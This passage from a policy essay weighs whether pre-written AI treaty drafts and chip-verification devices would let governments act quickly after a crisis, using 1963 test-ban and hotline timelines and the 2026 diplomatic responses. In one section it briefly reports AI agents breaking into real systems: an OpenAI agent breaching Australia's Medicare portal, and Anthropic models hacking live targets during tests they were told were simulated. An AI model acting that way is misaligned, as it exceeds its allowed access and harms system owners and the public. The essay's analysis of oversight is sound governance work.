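The approval needed after signing depends on the kind of agreement. The hotline memorandum took effect on the day the two negotiators signed it. The Senate consented to the test ban 50 days after the signing, but that treaty did not shut down any private business. A treaty that forced American companies to stop training models and move their chips would probably also need a new law from Congress. Officials could draft that law early, though opponents would then have longer to organise against it.

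Preparation could save the most time on verification equipment. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers might need almost two years to design and test one kind of secure device for monitoring chips. Political urgency after a shock could not make up for a late start. Engineers could begin now without a treaty text, although each government would eventually want to examine the designs itself.

### How long an opening would have to last

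A ready draft matters only if the opening closes after prepared governments would have finished but before unprepared ones would have. A simple calculation shows how narrow that range can be. Suppose an opening is equally likely to close on any day and lasts m days on average. The chance that it is still open after t days is then

e^(−t/m).

In 1963 the three governments took 23 days to get from Khrushchev's offer to an initialled treaty. Without the August 1962 draft, they might have taken about 44 days, assuming officials spent 34 days writing a draft, as they did in 1962, and then ten days negotiating.

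| Average length of the opening | Chance of finishing with a draft (23 days) | Chance without one (44 days) | Gain from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 46% | 23% | 23 points |
| 180 days | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Two years | 97% | 94% | 3 points |

The draft also helps little when the opening is very short. If openings lasted five days on average, even the prepared governments would succeed only 1% of the time. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because real openings don't close at a steady rate and nobody knows how long one for AI would last. Accounting for the chance that no opening ever comes would reduce every gain in the table.

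The same formula gives much lower odds when verification causes the delay. If governments refused to sign until they had a tested device that took two years to develop, an opening that lasts 180 days on average would have less than a 2% chance of still being open when the device was ready. They could instead sign first, let inspectors count chips by hand, and add the devices later, but they would then depend on access to data centres, which both governments are likely to resist. Having the devices ready beforehand would give them an alternative.

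### Problems with writing terms early

Numbers written into a draft can become outdated before anyone needs them. If training methods have kept getting three times more efficient each year, a developer can now do with 10^24 FLOP about what took 3 × 10^24 when MIRI published its draft in November 2025. MIRI's draft lets the technical body update the thresholds, subject to a veto by the American and Chinese council members. A drafter could also leave the number blank, as the Western governments did with the inspection quota in their comprehensive draft of August 1962, but they and the Soviets then failed to agree on that quota. An early draft can therefore save work on the articles around a number, but governments would still have to bargain over the number itself.

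Terms drafted early may also be bad, and Friedman's observation about the ideas that are lying around applies equally to poor ones. The Patriot Act became law in the United States 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and several of its surveillance powers came from earlier proposals that Congress had not adopted. In the test ban talks, the 1958 estimate of 180 detection posts continued to influence research for years after scientists had reason to doubt it. A treaty would be harder to correct than a national law, because one government could block the change.

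Expiry dates, like the five-year term Finke recommends, would limit the damage, as would preparing separate pieces instead of one large agreement. Some researchers want a halt lasting decades and others would let supervised development continue, but both plans require knowing where the chips are and what they are used for. Governments could prepare that part without choosing between the plans, and would waste less work if they later rejected one.

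The prepared text may also lack what governments need after the next shock, as happened with the anthrax letters and, to some extent, in 2026. If governments had adopted the MIRI draft the day after an AI agent broke into someone's computers, its limits on training new models would not have stopped the same agent from doing it again. They might have slowed the arrival of more capable successors, but officials dealing with a break-in would first want to know what had happened, who else was affected and how to shut the agent down.

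The convention on early notification that governments adopted after Chernobyl is a closer model for that situation. An AI version would have to define a reportable incident, name an office in each country to receive reports, set a deadline and list what the report must contain. A private company may know about an AI incident long before its government does, so each country would also need a domestic law requiring the company to report it. The 1986 drafters mostly avoided this difficulty. Such a text would not limit AI development, but it would be short and require little.

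Finally, a private draft commits no government, however well it is written. Private ideas do sometimes become official ones, as Schelling's and Gorkin's did before the hotline. A government sympathetic to limits could formally propose a text that it expected the United States or China to refuse. The Americans at least learned from the Soviet refusal of August 1962 that the main dispute was over underground tests. A refusal with reasons from Washington or Beijing would be more useful to the next drafter than another private text that neither government has answered.

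### The break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

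World leaders were paying attention to AI. At the UN General Assembly that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026). A small group of Western leaders had begun organising a response by text message. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, to join, Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney had his own proposal for a "technology stability" body to set norms and constraints.

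| Date | Response | Main content | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Mandatory testing before release, shared incident reports, a possible international institution | Neither signed |
| 25–26 September | American and Chinese statements after the Washington summit | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both agreed |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Common methods of evaluation, incident alerts, shutdown mechanisms | Neither signed |
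| 19 November | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | Both agreed, without definitions |
| 23 November | Appeal by the UN Secretary-General | A framework for managing AI risks within a year | Addressed to all UN members |

The statement of 21 September refers directly to the break-ins. Leaders from 20 countries, including the prime minister of Australia, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The statement, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Hallas (2026) notes in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that this institution resembles a global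 body proposed by Anthropic. Convening states at a threshold is also close to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, though the leaders may have arrived at the idea independently.

That month, President Trump instead brought together several AI executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to go ahead at full speed.

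The Paris Call followed 49 days after the September statement. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine signatory countries, although early press reports named six. Five of the nine had also signed the September statement. Developers promise outside evaluation "where appropriate" and mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories see value in sharing information about incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

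The Paris Call cites the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, and the September statement, and says that such efforts "laid the groundwork". Most of this groundwork consisted of voluntary promises and general principles, and so did the Call itself, as Friedman would have expected. But governments that wanted only voluntary promises would also have picked those earlier texts, so the resemblance doesn't show whether the texts or the preference came first.

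UN Secretary-General António Guterres made his appeal on 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He suggested that countries start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Governments would need such methods more than most other things, and his appeal confirms that they do not yet have them.

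Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The summit also showed that many countries want more computing power. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, any sizeable pool would have to operate at a monitored site. Drafters who want those countries to join would have to offer them access to computing along with the restrictions.

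### Missing text or missing will

The obstacle to limits on AI development in 2026 was a lack of political will, which a better text would not have done much to change. A detailed draft agreement had been public since November 2025, and no government is known to have proposed it or anything similar. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign the declaration, even though it contained no enforceable commitments. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that ten days later Trump said he opposed regulations that "seek to control and suppress SI", his name for AI, and would not allow them. His government had tightened restrictions on AI chip sales to China three days before he met Xi.

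The United States' refusal in Paris is weaker evidence that it would reject smaller measures. In September it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, which is similar to one part of the Paris Call. It may have objected more to the forum or the other commitments than to sharing information.

The governments that did sign wrote and signed two declarations within two months, so they could draft quickly, yet they did not bind even themselves. They may have seen little point in a binding treaty without the United States, because American companies ran the AI systems in the reported break-ins and such a treaty would not properly reach those companies. The signatories also had not decided what they wanted, since they agreed to explore whether to have a mechanism and what it might cover. Preparation could help here even before there is more political will, because someone has to work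 out the options and compare them.

A lack of prepared text is a more plausible explanation for the limited results between the United States and China. Their September statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost the same words to describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. So officials had agreed on some language, but only about as much as the two sentences on communications in the American disarmament plan of April 1962. By October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome at Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

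In Shenzhen the presidents agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Trump then told NBC that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the promise about military decisions would work. If officials had brought a page of definitions that both sides had already cleared, the presidents might have approved it. But they may have preferred the vagueness, which let Trump endorse guardrails on the same day that he attacked strong regulation. The easiest way to find out would be for one side to propose a specific text. If the other side refused it without proposing changes, it could no longer blame the lack of an agreement on a lack of drafting.

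Kingdon's work suggests that officials who have signed these declarations may feel they have dealt with the problem, and the window may close with little done. But the announcements can also be a start. MIRI puts secure channels between officials in the second stage of its path to an agreement, after a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and before joint tests of verification methods. By agreeing to the channel, the two governments have begun that stage, though they have not announced the promise.

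It is also too early to call the response to the break-ins a failure by historical standards. By 5 December, 128 days had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July. The conventions after Chernobyl took 153 days, and the test ban took 270. The 270th day after Anthropic's disclosure is 26 April 2027. But the break-ins were a much milder shock than the ones that led to those agreements, and governments may need a worse one before they consider limits.

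The incident channel will be a quicker test. In 1963 the hotline negotiators signed their memorandum 76 days after the Soviet government accepted the idea. The same interval after the September statements ends on 11 December. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and that their leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida. A memorandum for the AI channel could be as short as the one for the hotline. It would need to specify which incidents each side must report, to which office and how soon. Even a one-month deadline would be a large improvement on the three months that passed before Australia learned about its Medicare portal.
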